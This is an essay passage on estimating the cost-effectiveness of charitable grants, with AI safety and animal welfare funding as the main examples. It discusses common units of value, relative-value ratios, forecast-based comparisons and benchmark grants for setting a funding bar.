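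In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Michaël Trazzi (2025) asked for public cost-effectiveness estimates of AI safety charities, like those GiveWell publishes for global health charities. Commenters explained why there are so few. Michael Dickens said that the inputs would be largely made up, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the results, though he still wanted more people to try. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy added that estimates go out of date quickly, for example when an election removes from power the party that an organisation works with. Neel Nanda suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve under stated assumptions. Readers who reject the assumptions could then ignore the estimate or look for one that fits their own.

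A common unit works best where the benefits are similar. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy converts reductions in early death, illness and poverty into a single unit where possible, then funds each area until an extra dollar would do the same amount of good in any of them. Oehlsen also cautions against mistaking a clear analysis for the truth.

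### Combining the approaches

A funder can use a model for the parts of a grant's effect that are easy to estimate and ratios for the rest. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, provides one way to do this. For *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, it forecast a concrete outcome for each of 18 AI safety proposals if the proposal received no donation, part of the amount requested, or all of it. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the forecast chance of winning support from 250 members of parliament in G7 countries outside the United States rose from 39% with no donation to 70% with $1 million. For AI Safety Camp, a research programme, the forecast chance that recognised safety organisations would adopt two of its projects rose from 16% with no donation to 26% with $50,000.

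The camp gained about 6.5 times as many percentage points per dollar. FutureSearch points out that the two outcomes aren't equally valuable, so this doesn't make the camp the better choice. But the evaluator now only has to judge whether the parliamentary support is worth more than 6.5 times as much as the adopted projects. This works only if the forecasts are right and most of each grant's value comes through the chosen outcome.

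Sempere (2023), in *Relative values for animal suffering and ACE Top Charities*, combined all three approaches. He first valued a year of life for several animals in healthy human years. He then built explicit models of three projects, including the Fish Welfare Initiative, and valued other charities mostly as multiples of those three. For example, his estimate for Compassion USA gave equal weight to two comparisons: 0.05 to 10 times the value of the Open Wing Alliance, and the same range of multiples for a typical leading charity.

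Because every charity's value was in the same unit, Sempere could include harm. He thought a year of a farmed cow's life was probably bad for the cow but might be good, and gave it an 80% interval of −0.2 to 0.1 healthy human years.

Sempere gave his estimates at most one star out of five for quality and offered them mainly as a template. The published code for the Fish Welfare Initiative also contains a mistake. It values an improvement that lasts for part of a fish's life by dividing the value of a year by the length of the life, instead of multiplying the two. For a fish that lives two years, the result is a quarter of what it should be. The error carries over to every charity he valued partly by comparison with this one, so the few models that a hybrid's other estimates depend on deserve the most careful checking.

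### Deciding whether to fund anything

A funder can't decide whether to make a grant from ratios alone. If A is worth 3 times as much as B, both may be excellent, a waste of money, or even harmful. In Gooen's example, two people agree on the ratio between two projects to develop meat substitutes, but one thinks both do more harm than good because of their effects on insects.

Funders with a common unit can set a minimum standard for grants. For grants to help people alive today, Coefficient Giving at one point required benefits of roughly 1,000 times the cost. An organiser can apply such a standard to a list of ratios only if they know the value of at least one item in the funder's unit.

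Including a benchmark grant in the list would also work. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* suggests that funders who don't calculate well can keep a few familiar examples, note how each compares with their bar, and judge new grants against them. If the benchmark is a $100,000 grant that the funder considers only just worth making, and its value is set at 1, a $400,000 grant has to be worth at least 4 to meet the bar.

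Money can serve as the benchmark. Respondents to *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* also valued $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker, and the median answer implied that one extra alignment researcher was worth $125,000, which the blogger rounded to $100,000. A commenter noted that this was still 4 to 5 times what it cost MATS, a training programme for such researchers, to take one more person, which suggests that MATS should expand. Another replied that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the typical graduate in the survey question, and that somebody also has to pay for the preparation people do before they apply. A dollar benchmark makes this argument possible, but evaluators still have to define exactly what the money buys.

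Even a well-chosen benchmark covers only the grants on the list. Stein-Perlman calculates that finding a new $1 million project at 10 times the bar gains as much value as spending $9 million at the bar. Correctly funding a $1 million project at 1.5 times the bar, or rejecting one at half the bar, gains the equivalent of $500,000. A funder with limited staff time may therefore gain more by looking for new projects than by refining its ranking of existing applications.
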